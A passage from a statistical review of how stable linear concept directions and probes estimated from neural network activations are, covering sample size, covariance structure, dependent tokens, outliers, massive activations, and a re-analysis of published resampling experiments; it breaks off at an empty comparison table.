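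Differences between the classes make interpolation harder. An example that lies far out on its own side needs less weight, or possibly none. This adds roughly (nΔ/2p)² to the relative variance of the yᵢβᵢ. Wang and Thrampoulidis therefore require an upper limit on the signal as well as a lower limit on p. In their simulations with 1,500 dimensions and up to 150 examples, the share of support vectors fell as the class means moved apart.

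The interpolating direction has a simple relation to the difference of means. With an intercept, all concept examples have the same score and so do all references, which means that w is perpendicular to every within-class deviation. The shortest such vector is a multiple of d minus its projection onto the span of the deviations. When Σ = I, the projection removes about 1/γ of the squared length of d, so the squared cosine to the target is

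(1 − 1/γ) · Δ²/(Δ² + 4γ).

This is also the limit of ridge as λ goes to zero. As γ grows, the SVM direction approaches the difference of means, and the exact covariance of d becomes a good approximation to that of the SVM direction once their lengths are matched.

### Accurate classification along an unstable direction

With 32 concept examples and 32 references in 2,048 dimensions, Σ = I, and Δ = 10, the aspect ratio is 32. The squared cosine between the difference of means and its target is then 100/(100 + 128) = 0.44, which gives a cosine of 0.66 and an angle of about 49 degrees. The redraw cosine is also 0.44, so two analysts who each collected their own examples would get directions about 64 degrees apart.

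Both analysts' probes would nevertheless classify new examples almost perfectly. The estimated direction separates the classes by 0.66 × 10 = 6.6 standard deviations, so a threshold halfway between the means classifies 99.95% of held-out examples correctly. Overfitting in the usual sense therefore does not explain the accuracy. More than half of the direction's squared length is noise, but the noise is spread over about 2,000 coordinates and is independent of the variation in a new activation. It adds only random scatter to the scores, which is small compared with a gap of 6.6 standard deviations.

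The table shows what happens with more or fewer examples.

| Examples in total | Held-out accuracy | Cosine to target | Redraw cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97.8% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 99.95% | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 256 | 99.999% | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 1,024 | Over 99.999% | 0.96 | 0.93 |

An analyst who stopped collecting examples when accuracy levelled off would stop somewhere in the first two rows. Those examples are enough to detect the concept, but steering with the direction, or comparing it with another concept's direction, requires several hundred more.

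Changing the method hardly helps. By the rough calculation above, the yᵢβᵢ have a relative standard deviation of 0.24, so one of them would have to be more than four standard deviations below average to become negative, and all 64 examples should be support vectors in nearly every sample. (Wang and Thrampoulidis's theorem would require at least 2,725 dimensions, but its constants are conservative.) The hard-margin SVM then has a cosine of 0.65 to the target and lies only 10 degrees from the difference of means. Unpenalized logistic regression converges to the hard-margin SVM's direction. Carmichael and Marron proved that a soft-margin SVM with a small enough C returns the difference of means exactly, so the directions at the two extremes of C are only 10 degrees apart. The Fisher direction with a pseudo-inverse does much worse, with a cosine of about 0.12 and an accuracy of 72%.

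### When a few directions hold most of the variance

Published results show that real activations can't have an identity covariance. For the network with 1.9 million dimensions per layer, Schmalwasser and colleagues' result corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.46 when both sets are redrawn. With 60 images per set, 4γ is about 63,000. If Σ were the identity, a cosine of 0.46 would require the classes to be about 230 standard deviations apart, and a classifier would almost never make a mistake. Nicolson and colleagues report accuracies of 80 to 95%. Their networks and concepts are different, but that cannot explain such a large gap.

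The usual alternative is a spiked covariance, in which a few directions have much more variance than the rest. We keep the 64 examples, 2,048 dimensions, total variance of 2,048 and |δ|² = 100, but put half of the variance into 20 coordinates. The variance is then about 51 in each of these coordinates and about 0.5 in each of the others. We spread δ evenly over all coordinates.

The typical cosine between the difference of means and δ is still 0.66, because it depends only on the total variance. Accuracy falls sharply. For the difference of means, with Wang and Jiang's error formula, it is

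Φ( |δ|² / (2√(δᵀΣδ + 4 tr(Σ²)/n)) ).

The trace of Σ² adds up the squared variances, so the 20 noisy coordinates dominate it. The trace rises from 2,048 to about 53,000, and accuracy drops from 99.95% to about 80%. The direction is as unstable as before, but the analyst can now see from the accuracy that something is wrong.

For a given accuracy, the difference of means varies less in direction from sample to sample under the spiked model than under the identity model. Suppose it classifies 90% of held-out examples correctly. The redraw cosine is then only 0.20 with an identity covariance, but 0.54 with the spiked covariance, because δ must be longer to overcome the noise in the 20 coordinates.

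Methods that suppress noisy directions restore part of the gap between accuracy and stability. In the spiked example with |δ|² = 100, ridge with λ close to zero has an effective penalty κ of about 21, so on average it shrinks the 20 noisy coordinates to about 30% of their size relative to the others. It classifies about 99% of new examples correctly, but its cosine to δ is only 0.73. The comparison with the difference of means is fair because β and δ are almost parallel here.

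Concentrated variance also makes it harder for the SVM to interpolate. Hsu and colleagues replace p with two effective dimensions. The first is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, and the second is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. Both equal p when Σ = I, but in the spiked example they are 79 and 40. The theorem requires the first to be much larger than n and the second to be much larger than n log n. With 64 examples, n log n is 266, so the theorem no longer applies. The relative standard deviation of the yᵢβᵢ rises to about 0.9, which would make several of them negative, and the corresponding examples would no longer be support vectors.

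The same paper illustrates the effect with 32 training points and 32,769 features. All 32 points were support vectors when the effective dimensions were 108 and 22, but only 18 were when they were 3.2 and 2.2. The value of 22 in the first case is well below n log n, so the theorem's conditions are evidently stricter than necessary, at least for features like these.

Candès and Sur's separability threshold is the same however the variance is distributed, as long as Σ has an inverse, because rescaling a coordinate doesn't change whether a hyperplane can separate the samples. An unpenalized fit can therefore still separate the classes by putting very large weights on coordinates that hardly vary. A penalty limits the size of such weights, so a penalized SVM or logistic regression may misclassify some training examples even when a separating hyperplane exists.

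## Unequal spread, dependent examples and outliers in activations

Most of the formulas so far assume independent examples from two normal populations that share an invertible covariance matrix. Activations can violate every part of this assumption. Depending on the violation, the target direction changes, the variance grows by a constant factor, or the variance no longer falls as 1/n.

### Unequal covariances move the target

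Striped photographs and random photographs probably don't vary in the same way. This doesn't affect the target of the difference of means, which is δ whatever the covariances are. It does affect the Fisher direction, because S pools the deviations from both sets. If a share π₁ of the examples shows the concept and π₀ = 1 − π₁ does not, S estimates π₁Σ₁ + π₀Σ₀, and the target is

(π₁Σ₁ + π₀Σ₀)⁻¹δ.

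The shares depend on how many examples of each kind the analyst collected, so adding references changes the target as well as reducing the noise.

Suppose δ = (3, 3) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 9 among concept examples and 9 and 1 among references. The table gives large-sample results for 50 concept examples and normally distributed activations. Angles are measured from the first axis. The last column is the AUROC, the probability that a random concept example scores higher than a random reference along the target.

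| References | Angle of the target | Standard deviation of the estimated angle | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45° | 9.5° | 91% |
| 100 | 60° | 7.0° | 90% |
| 500 | 78° | 2.3° | 87% |
| 5,000 | 83° | 1.1° | 85% |
| No limit | 84° | 0.9° | 85% |

Increasing the number of references from 50 to 500 turns the target direction by 33 degrees, more than three times the sampling error at 50. The estimated direction becomes much more stable but separates the classes less well, because differences among the concept examples count for less in S. The direction from unpenalized logistic regression shifts in the same way, since its limit with unlimited, normally distributed references uses only the references' covariance.

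One remedy is to weight the two covariances equally. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (Zhang, 2026) shows that (Σ₁ + Σ₀)⁻¹δ maximises the mean difference between a random score from each class, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. For normal scores, this also maximises the AUROC. With equal weights, the target stays at 45 degrees whatever the set sizes, but half of the covariance estimate comes from the 50 concept examples. With 5,000 references, the standard deviation of the angle is 6.8 degrees instead of 1.1.

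The drift occurs only when the class covariances differ in shape. If one is a multiple of the other, the class shares don't affect the direction (*Minimally Informed Linear Discriminant Analysis*, 2023). When the shapes differ, a single direction may not be enough. *Sparse quadratic classification rules via linear dimension reduction* (2017) computes one direction from each class's covariance and classifies with both. In the example above, these two directions are 77 degrees apart.

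For fixed shares, the variance around the target still falls like 1/n.

### Tokens from the same document

A few documents can provide thousands of examples if every token counts as one. But tokens from the same document share a topic, an author and a style, so they carry less information than the same number of tokens from separate documents.

Take one coordinate with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between two tokens from the same document. The average of m tokens from that document has variance

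(σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. For 50 documents of 100 tokens each and ρ = 0.2, it is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 5,000 tokens count as about 240 independent ones. Longer documents hardly help, because 50 documents cannot count as more than 50/0.2 = 250 independent tokens.

The variance still falls as one over the number of documents, so dependence changes only the constant, but this constant differs between directions. With the same 5,000 tokens, a direction that tracks the topic and has ρ = 0.9 has an effective sample size of 55, while one with ρ = 0.01 has about 2,500. The error in the difference of means is therefore concentrated in directions that distinguish documents, and its covariance is no longer proportional to Σ.

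Dependence between tokens affects the covariance estimate less. For normal activations, the squared deviations of two tokens have correlation ρ², so the design effect for a variance is 1 + 99 × 0.04 ≈ 5. The 5,000 tokens therefore give about as much information about a variance as 1,000 independent tokens.

Language-model datasets can be far more clustered than this example. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran 5,000 texts, totalling about 19.5 million tokens, through each model. For estimating a mean, those tokens would be equivalent to only about 25,000 independent tokens at ρ = 0.2. Clustering matters less for finding the largest activations, which was the paper's aim.

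The simplest solution is to use one vector per document. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) averages the activations over all tokens of a response before fitting a probe. The sample size is then the number of documents rather than the number of tokens, and the difference of means is unchanged if the documents are equally long. However, averaging changes the population direction that the Fisher direction estimates, because S now estimates the covariance of document averages.

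A more serious problem arises when every example in a set shares the same random shift, for instance because all the prompts follow one template. Bodnar, Mazur and Parolya (2016) analyse a model of this kind in *Central limit theorems for functionals of large sample covariance matrix*. Adding examples does not shrink the shift in the sample average, and the shift cancels from every deviation, so it does not affect S. The variance of the difference of means therefore levels off at the variance of the shift instead of falling like 1/n, and this cannot be detected from the sample alone. In Noël's experiment, changing the wording of the prompts turned the direction far more than switching to other items did. Only examples from several templates or sources reduce the error from a shared shift.

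### One extreme example

The influence function of an estimator measures how much it changes when a tiny share of the data moves to a given point. For the Fisher direction, adding one concept example at a displacement r from the concept mean changes β̂ by approximately

(1/n) · [(1/π₁ − rᵀβ)Σ⁻¹r + β].

The term 1/π₁ comes from the change in the concept average, and rᵀβ comes from the change in the covariance. The final β affects only the length. Because r appears twice in the product, the change can grow with the square of the displacement.

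Prendergast and Smith (2019), in *Influence functions for Linear Discriminant Analysis*, credit Croux and Dehon with the two-class result and extend it to any number of classes. They also measure an example's influence by how far the scores before and after the change are from perfectly correlated. For two classes, this measure is proportional to the example's squared distance from the line through the class means, in units of within-class spread, multiplied by (1/π₁ − rᵀβ)². An outlier on that line therefore doesn't change the direction, however far it is from the class means.

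The influence function is a linear approximation, so it can be inaccurate for very large outliers. The table compares it with the exact result of adding one concept example to two sets of 100 examples, with Σ = I and Δ = 2. Before the addition, the sample means and covariance equal their population values.

| Displacement along δ | Displacement across δ | Turn of the Fisher direction, by influence function | Turn of the Fisher direction, exact | Turn of the difference of means |
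|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.9° | 0.8° | 0.9° |
| 0 | 100 | 26° | 0.6° | 26° |
| −10 | 10 | 50° | 21° | 3° |
| −100 | 100 | 134° | 45° | 44° |

An example displaced by 100 across δ rotates the difference of means by 26 degrees. It hardly moves the Fisher direction, because it also inflates the estimated variance along the displacement, and multiplying by S⁻¹ then removes most of the effect. The example at (−10, 10) distorts the Fisher direction far more, because it creates a false correlation between the two coordinates, which Fisher's method then corrects for.

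Moving this outlier further away cannot turn the Fisher direction by more than about 45 degrees. At that limit, the direction is perpendicular to the displacement, so the displacement no longer affects the scores. The difference of means has no such limit, and is 129 degrees from δ when the outlier is at (−1,000, 1,000).

Looking for distant points is therefore an unreliable way to find harmful ones. Prendergast and Smith tested this on 13 chemical measurements of wines from three grape varieties. The most distant wine was also the most influential, but the second most distant had little influence, and the second most influential wine ranked 15th by distance.

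Heavy tails make such examples common. The difference of means keeps its 1/n rate as long as the variances are finite, but the Fisher direction also needs finite fourth moments, because it depends on estimated variances. Suppose the activations follow a multivariate t distribution with f degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails for smaller f. In the large-sample variance of the Fisher direction, (4 + Δ²)/n then becomes

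(4 + Δ²(f − 2)/(f − 4))/n.

At Δ = 2 and f = 5, this is twice the normal value. When f is 4 or less, neither the sample variances nor the Fisher direction converges at the usual rate.

Wenkmann and Garreau justify their assumption about tails by noting that activations are typically bounded. A bound guarantees that all moments are finite, so the 1/n rate holds once there are enough examples. If the bound is very large, however, that may take far more examples than anyone has.

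### Massive activations and narrow cones

Some language models produce very large activation values. An established criterion counts a coordinate as a massive activation if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median absolute value for the same token. Chen and colleagues found that 20 of 24 recent open models had activations that met this criterion. In Qwen3-8B, the peak was 17,664, while the median for the same token was about 3. Across all the models, peaks ranged from the low hundreds to about 700,000, with the highest in a version of Gemma 3.

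These very large activations are fairly predictable. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they arise in one layer and pass to later layers, and that the affected token's properties are nearly the same across inputs. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes the usual pattern as an outlier in a fixed coordinate on the start token. In small models given a separate, protected channel for their answers, the outlier formed again inside that channel.

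A value that is the same for every input adds nothing to the variance and cancels from the difference of means, so an analyst who uses only the last token of each text may never notice it. But in an average over all tokens, the start token's contribution depends on the text's length. A start-token value of 17,664 adds 177 to the average of a 100-token text but 161 to that of a 110-token text. Differences in length therefore produce variance in this coordinate and, if the concept texts are longer on average, a spurious component of δ. Leaving the start token out of the average prevents both.

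Many papers report a related property called anisotropy, meaning that activations are unevenly spread over directions. They often measure it by the average cosine between random pairs of activations. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports averages between 0.86 and 0.99 in 21 language models. Anisotropy also occurs outside transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average of 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, which has a different architecture.

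These cosines are of little use for judging sampling error. If the activations have mean μ and total variance T, the average cosine is roughly |μ|²/(|μ|² + T), so a value of 0.99 means only that T is about 1% of |μ|². The common offset μ cancels when the analyst subtracts one average from another. Sampling error depends on how evenly the variance is spread over directions. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) makes a similar distinction and uses IsoScore, a measure based on the covariance's eigenvalues.

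Models with the same average cosine can differ greatly in how many principal components account for the variance of their activations. In the data of Holmström and colleagues, OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have an average cosine of 0.99, but at the layers examined, OPT needs 3,477 components to account for 98% of the variance, while Qwen3 needs two. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) links such differences to massive activations. Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose activations peak near 8,000, has middle layers where one or two components explain 50 to 90% of the variance, while Llama-3-8B, whose activations peak at only 30 to 40, needs hundreds.

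Start tokens could account for much of this concentration. If one token in 30 has a value of 17,664 in some coordinate and the rest are near zero, that coordinate has a variance of about 10 million. Four thousand other coordinates with a variance of 10 each have a total variance of only 40,000. The variance relevant to a concept direction may be much less concentrated if the analyst excludes start tokens.

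Where variance remains concentrated in a few dominant directions, the concept may lie outside them. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify which of ten languages a text was in. At the layers with the most concentrated variance, probes restricted to the top components did no better than chance, while probes on the remaining directions were 96 to 99% accurate.

Removing the dominant directions can make the difference of means much more stable. Suppose each class has total variance 100, of which two directions hold 98, and δ is perpendicular to both with |δ|² = 4. With 100 examples per set, the difference of means has total variance 2 and a redraw cosine of roughly 0.67. Without the two directions, the total variance is 0.04 and the redraw cosine is 0.99. The variance falls as 1/n in both cases. If δ has a component along the removed directions, removing them also changes the vector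 being estimated.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is a milder remedy. Wenkmann and Garreau compared raw activations with two kinds of rescaling on their income-prediction network. The variability fell in all three cases as they added references, though its size, which depends on the units, differed.

### Exact linear constraints

With too few examples, S has no inverse even if Σ does. In some layers Σ itself has no inverse, so adding examples will not make S invertible.

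Layer normalisation is one cause. It subtracts from each activation the average of its p coordinates and divides the result by their standard deviation, so the coordinates sum to zero for every input. The network then multiplies coordinate j by a learned scale gⱼ and adds a learned shift bⱼ. The output x still satisfies one linear equation:

Σⱼ (xⱼ − bⱼ)/gⱼ = 0.

The activations therefore have no variance along the vector with entries 1/gⱼ. RMS normalisation, which many recent language models use instead, fixes the length of the vector before scaling but does not subtract the average. Fixing the length is not a linear constraint, so it does not make Σ singular.

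Inactive units are another cause. A rectified unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If a unit outputs zero for every concept example and every reference, its row and column in Σ are zero.

When both classes satisfy the same constraint, δ has no component along the constrained direction a. The pseudo-inverse of Σ then gives a sensible target. Adding any multiple of a to this target changes every score by the same constant, so the data cannot determine the component along a. A penalty on the weights sets that component to zero if the model has an intercept. The analyst can also remove a before fitting, which preserves the 1/n rate.

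Rounding can hide the problem by giving S an inverse. Suppose it leaves a variance of 10⁻⁶ along a. With 100 examples per set, the rounding error in the difference of means along a has a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 10⁻⁶). Dividing by the variance gives β a component along a that is typically about 141 in size. If the rest of β has length 2, the estimated direction is almost entirely rounding error.

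A constraint that holds only for the references is worse, because it makes the Fisher target grow without bound as references accumulate. For example, a unit may be zero for every reference but have mean 1 and variance 1 among concept examples, and be uncorrelated with the other coordinates. Its pooled variance is π₁, so its weight in the target is 1/π₁, which is 2 with equal sets and 11 with ten references per concept example. The direction eventually points along this one unit. Unpenalized logistic regression also fails, since the references cannot surround the concept average. A penalty keeps the weights finite, but the theorem of Wenkmann and Garreau still does not apply.

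### Activations as concentrated random vectors

Schnoor and colleagues defend the use of classical theory with a weaker assumption than normality. They consider functions φ that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the output never changes by more than the distance the input moves. An activation x is concentrated if every such function satisfies

P(|φ(x) − E[φ(x)]| ≥ t) ≤ C·exp(−(t/σ)^q) for all t > 0,

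where C, σ and q are positive constants that do not depend on the number of dimensions. Standard normal vectors have this property, and so does any Lipschitz function of them. Neural network layers are usually Lipschitz functions, so activations computed from normal noise, or from images that a generative network made out of such noise, are concentrated.

The assumption rules out the heaviest tails and supports the approximation that scores along a direction are normal within each class. The means and covariances are then enough to predict a probe's accuracy. Schnoor and colleagues found a close match for the concept "blue" in an image network, but their references were normal noise, for which the assumption holds almost by construction. Ying and colleagues provide a harder test with real text from a language model, where scores within each class were also largely normal. Averaging over the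 tokens of each response probably brought the scores closer to normal.

Real photographs and texts aren't guaranteed to be concentrated. Even when the inputs are concentrated, a network that stretches distances by a factor of 1,000 can make σ 1,000 times larger, and the bound may then be too loose to be useful. A mixed reference set can also make σ large. If random photographs form two distant clusters, scores along the line between them vary by about the distance between the clusters, so σ must be at least comparable to that distance.

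Concentrated variance is a more direct objection. The score along any unit vector is a 1-Lipschitz function, so its variance cannot exceed a fixed multiple of σ², whatever the number of dimensions. In many of the models that Holmström and colleagues measured, two components hold 98% of the variance at some layers, whether the layer has 1,024 dimensions or 5,120. The larger component then holds at least 49%. If total variance grows with layer width, so does the variance of this component, and no single σ can work for all widths.

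The assumption also concerns each activation separately, so it does not rule out dependence between examples. It does not prevent the Fisher target from drifting either, because two concentrated classes can still have covariances of different shapes. The exact formulas for the difference of means hold without this assumption.

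## Experiments that redraw the concept and reference samples

The large-sample formulas for all four estimators predict that, with a fixed concept set, the variance of the direction falls as 1/N, where N is the number of references (n₀ in the formulas above). Wenkmann and Garreau tested this prediction for all but the Fisher direction.

### Redrawing the references in four kinds of data

| Data | Models and layers | Concepts |
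|---|---|---|
| Images | ResNet-50, layer2 and layer3 | striped, zigzagged, dotted |
| Census records | small income classifier, input layer and first hidden layer | male, female |
| Text | BERT, encoder layers 2 and 4; SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, decoder layers 6 and 12 | positive, negative and neutral adjectives |
| Images with captions | CLIP, vision layers 4 and 8; LLaVA-1.5, vision layers 7 and 15 | striped, zigzagged, dotted |

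Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept set fixed and, for each N between 10 and 300, drew many reference sets, trained one direction on each, and computed the total variance of these directions. The current version of the paper uses 50 directions for each N, up from 10 in an earlier version, and averages the result over ten repeats. The last row of the table is closer to a second image experiment than to a test of combined image and text representations, because both the concepts and the layers are visual.

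Wenkmann and Garreau sampled the references with replacement from fixed pools, which ranged from 1,000 images to 50,000 texts. The experiments therefore measure how much directions vary around the direction the whole pool would give, but not the pool's own sampling error. For the difference of means, a pool of 1,000 adds an error variance of T₀/1,000, which at N = 300 is 30% of the measured T₀/300.

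### How closely the variance follows 1/N

Wenkmann and Garreau fitted the curve a/N + b to the measured variances. The first term shrinks as the number of references, N, grows, while b is the variance that would remain with unlimited references. If the variance followed 1/N exactly, b would be zero and the variance would fall 30-fold between N = 10 and N = 300. The table gives their fits for layer2 of ResNet-50 and the variances those fits imply.

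| Method | Fit | Variance at N = 10 | Variance at N = 300 | Share of the floor at N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.0999 | 0.87 | 0.126 | 80% |
| Linear SVM (hinge loss) | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.498 | 98% |
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.0106 | 0.73 | 0.035 | 31% |

The SVM's variance at N = 300 is almost entirely floor. Thirty times as many references reduced it by little more than a third.

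Wenkmann and Garreau's fits support a 1/N decline only for the difference of means, although they describe the decline as universal. The next table shows how many times smaller the fitted variance is at N = 300 than at N = 10. It includes the fits for other layers from the earlier version of the paper.

| Layer | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer2 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 21 |
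| ResNet-50, layer3 | 7.5 | 1.4 | 30 |
| Income classifier, input layer | 2.1 | 1.3 | 6.1 |
| Income classifier, hidden layer | 4.0 | 2.5 | 14 |
| BERT, encoder layer 2 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 30 |
| BERT, encoder layer 4 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 30 |

The two CLIP layers behave like ResNet-50 under logistic regression, with 7.4-fold and 6.2-fold falls. Wenkmann and Garreau also tested four other image networks. The results agreed with the theory to varying degrees, and some of the networks converged more slowly.

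The theorem on logistic regression concerns the limit of large N, so a variance floor at N = 300 doesn't refute it. The variance should also fall more slowly than 1/N until references greatly outnumber concept examples, and 300 references are only six times a typical concept set of 50. An analyst working at these sizes still can't count on halving the variance by doubling the references.

### Whether the vectors had unit length

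A total variance of 0.498 is hard to interpret without knowing how long the vectors are. Wenkmann and Garreau don't state whether they scaled the vectors to length 1 before computing the variance. If they did, the total variance is exactly 1 minus the redraw cosine. At N = 300, the redraw cosine for layer2 of ResNet-50 would then be 0.97 for the difference of means, 0.87 for logistic regression and 0.50 for the SVM. Two SVM directions that share the same concept examples would typically be 60 degrees apart.

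Two features of the fits suggest that the vectors did have unit length. First, the total variance of unit-length vectors can't exceed 1, and at N = 10 every published fit for the three methods lies between 0.24 and 0.97. Unscaled vectors from such different networks and loss functions would be unlikely to stay in so narrow a range. Second, the fitted variance of the difference of means in the income classifier's input layer has a floor of 0.115. Without scaling, that variance would be exactly T₀/N, which has no floor.

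Scaling can produce an apparent floor where none exists. For a fixed concept set, the unit-length difference of means has a total variance of about

k/(N + k),

where k is T₀ divided by the squared distance between the concept average and the reference mean. This variance goes to zero as N grows, but it can't rise above 1 at small N, so the curve is flatter there than a/N. Fitting a/N + b to it at N = 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 300 with k = 20 gives 6.2/N + 0.10. The floor of 0.0999 for logistic regression could therefore be a by-product of scaling.

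However, the difference of means has essentially no fitted floor in layer3 of ResNet-50 or in BERT, which is more consistent with unscaled vectors. Overall, it seems likely that the vectors were scaled, but the fits are inconclusive.

The SVM's floor is too high for this explanation. If its variance followed k/(N + k), a value of 0.50 at N = 300 would require k to be about 300, and the variance at N = 10 would then be 0.97, but the fitted value is 0.79. The SVM directions therefore improve much more slowly with N than scaling alone would suggest.

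### Possible causes of the SVM's floor

Sampling error in the concept set can't be the cause, because the concept set never changed.

Randomness in the optimiser is a plausible candidate. The standard software fits the SVM in small random steps, and if it stops before reaching the exact minimum, two fits to identical samples give different directions. Wenkmann and Garreau's seed test found nearly identical variance curves, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the test used logistic regression on the income classifier. Matching curves also show only that the amount of variance is the same for each seed, which could happen if every seed added the same amount of noise. A direct test would be to fit the SVM to one fixed sample many times with different seeds and measure the variance of the directions.

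Separable samples could also slow the decline. Layer2 of ResNet-50 has 512 channels, so even after averaging over positions there are more dimensions than examples (about 350), and some hyperplane almost certainly separates the concept examples from the references. A lightly penalised SVM then depends mainly on the references closest to the concept examples. Extreme values stabilise slowly as a sample grows. The variance of the largest of N standard normal numbers falls only from 0.34 at N = 10 to about 0.15 at N = 300, whereas the variance of their average falls 30-fold.

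This explanation requires that many examples lie outside the margin. If the variance were spread evenly over very many dimensions, every example would be a support vector and the SVM would return nearly the same direction as the difference of means, so the two methods should have similar variances. Their variances differ by a factor of 14 in layer2 at N = 300. This is further evidence that the variance of the activations is concentrated in relatively few directions, unless the optimiser causes the difference.

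A third possibility is that the concept examples make up a smaller share of the total weight as N grows, which can pull the SVM vector towards zero. Fifty concept examples have half of the total weight when N = 50 but only a seventh when N = 300. As the vector shrinks, so does its total variance, unless the vectors are scaled to unit length, which would magnify the noise in a short vector. This could matter most in the income classifier. Its layers are small enough for 300 references to surround the concept average, and its references include both men and women, so they overlap heavily with either concept. The SVM does have its highest floor, 0.66, in this network's input layer, but logistic regression also has its highest floor there.

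Wenkmann and Garreau's theory for concept activation regions helps to narrow down the causes. These regions come from a non-linear SVM, and the theorem also covers a linear SVM that has no intercept and gives both classes equal weight. If no activation is longer than K and the penalty is λ, replacing one reference moves the exact minimiser by at most 2K/(λN). Adding up the effects of all N references gives

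total variance ≤ 2K²/(λ²N).

An exactly fitted SVM of this kind therefore can't have a permanent floor before scaling. But with K = 1 and λ = 0.01, the bound is still 67 at N = 300, so it doesn't rule out a long plateau at realistic sizes. In CLIP, the measured floors for concept activation regions were small, with fits of 2.91/N + 0.0168 and 1.09/N + 0.0135. These regions also use the hinge loss, so that loss doesn't always produce a high floor.

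### Changing one setting at a time

Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the settings of their method on the income classifier. Variance fell as N increased in the input layer and two hidden layers, but its size differed substantially between layers. It also fell with all three optimisers (Adam, AdamW and plain stochastic gradient descent) and with raw, standardised and max-scaled activations. Because these tests used logistic regression on a small network, they don't show whether a different optimiser would remove the SVM's variance floor in ResNet-50.

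Of the three penalties compared (C = 0.25, 1 and 4), the heaviest, C = 0.25, gave the lowest variance. If the vectors had unit length, the lower variance reflects a steadier direction rather than shorter vectors. This is expected in theory, because a heavier penalty moves logistic regression towards the difference of means. But the penalty also changes the direction being estimated, so the steadier direction isn't necessarily a better estimate of the original one.

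Larger concept sets also made the directions more stable, but the paper doesn't estimate how fast the variability falls. Each concept set in these experiments was a subsample of a limited pool, which can make the variability appear to fall too fast. Suppose the pool holds 50 examples and the analyst draws M of them without replacement. The variance of the concept average is then (T₁/M)(1 − M/50), which at M = 40 is a fifth of the variance for 40 newly collected examples. At M = 50 it is zero, because every draw is the same set.

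Wenkmann and Garreau also timed the fits to find the best use of limited compute. They advise analysts who need a stable direction to train it once on a large reference set instead of several times on smaller ones. For the difference of means, a single run is more convenient but no more stable. With the same concept set, the average of ten vectors from 300 references each is identical to the vector from all 3,000.

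For the SVM in layer2 of ResNet-50, their own fit supports the opposite advice, which is to average several directions rather than enlarge the reference set. Extrapolated to 3,000 references, the fit gives a single direction a variance of 0.489, compared with 0.498 at 300 references. Averaging ten independent directions from 300 references each would reduce the variance to about 0.05. If the ten vectors have unit length, the redraw cosine of such averages is about 0.91, compared with 0.50 for a single direction. Averaging works here because it also reduces optimiser noise and dependence on a few extreme references, which a larger reference set may not remove.

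### Redrawing both sets

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) redrew both the concept examples and the references. They used photographs of birds labelled with attributes, and took activations from a ResNet-18 network with fixed weights. For ten attributes and ten bird classes, they computed the difference of means from 40, 160 and 400 examples in total, with 250 redraws in each setting. They repeated the procedure with three network seeds.

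Schnoor and colleagues report that the "directional variance" fell approximately as 1/N, where N is the total number of examples. Elsewhere in the paper, they use this term for the variance of the vector's component along the gradient of the network's output. If the decline were exactly 1/N, the variance at 160 examples would be a quarter of its value at 40, and the variance at 400 would be a tenth of that value.

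The formula for the difference of means holds for any distribution with a finite covariance, so a large departure from it would have suggested that the photographs weren't independent or that the pool was too small. The result confirms that ordinary labelled images can behave like independent samples at these sizes. The experiment didn't include the SVM or logistic regression, so it provides no evidence about their slow decline.

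### Language models

In BERT, the fits of Wenkmann and Garreau give the following variances at N = 300.

| Method | Encoder layer 2 | Encoder layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.134 | 0.110 |
| Linear SVM | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| Difference of means | 0.008 | 0.011 |

If the vectors had unit length, the difference of means had a redraw cosine of about 0.99. Part of this stability may come from the two sets being easy to separate, since the concept sets are hand-picked adjectives and the reference pool comes from film reviews, and they may differ in much more than sentiment. For SmolLM2, a newer model that generates text, the paper plots the variances without giving fitted values.

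Experiments on steering vectors redraw whole contrast pairs, so the concept and reference samples change together. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports cosine similarities above 0.9 between vectors computed from 100 pairs and the vector computed from a set of 500 pairs that includes those 100. Sampling theory can correct for this overlap.

Let D be the 500-pair vector and T the total variance of the pair differences. The vector from a random subset of 100 pairs has an error variance of (T/100)(1 − 100/500) around D. A cosine of 0.9 between that vector and D then implies that T is about 29|D|². Subtracting D's own error variance, T/500, from |D|² gives an estimate of the squared length of the true target. Vectors from two independent samples of 100 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.76 with each other and about 0.87 with the target. These directions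 are still fairly stable, but two of them would typically be 40 degrees apart.

Resampling within one set of prompts can't reveal how much the direction depends on their format, even if every resample gives a very similar direction. In Noël's experiment, changing only the wording turned the direction by about 68 degrees. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a larger effect for function vectors, which represent a task that a model has picked up from examples in its prompt. Vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

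### Predictions and measurements

The table compares the main predictions with the experiments of Wenkmann and Garreau and, where it mentions birds, of Schnoor and colleagues.

| Prediction | Measurement | Borne out? |
|---|---|---|
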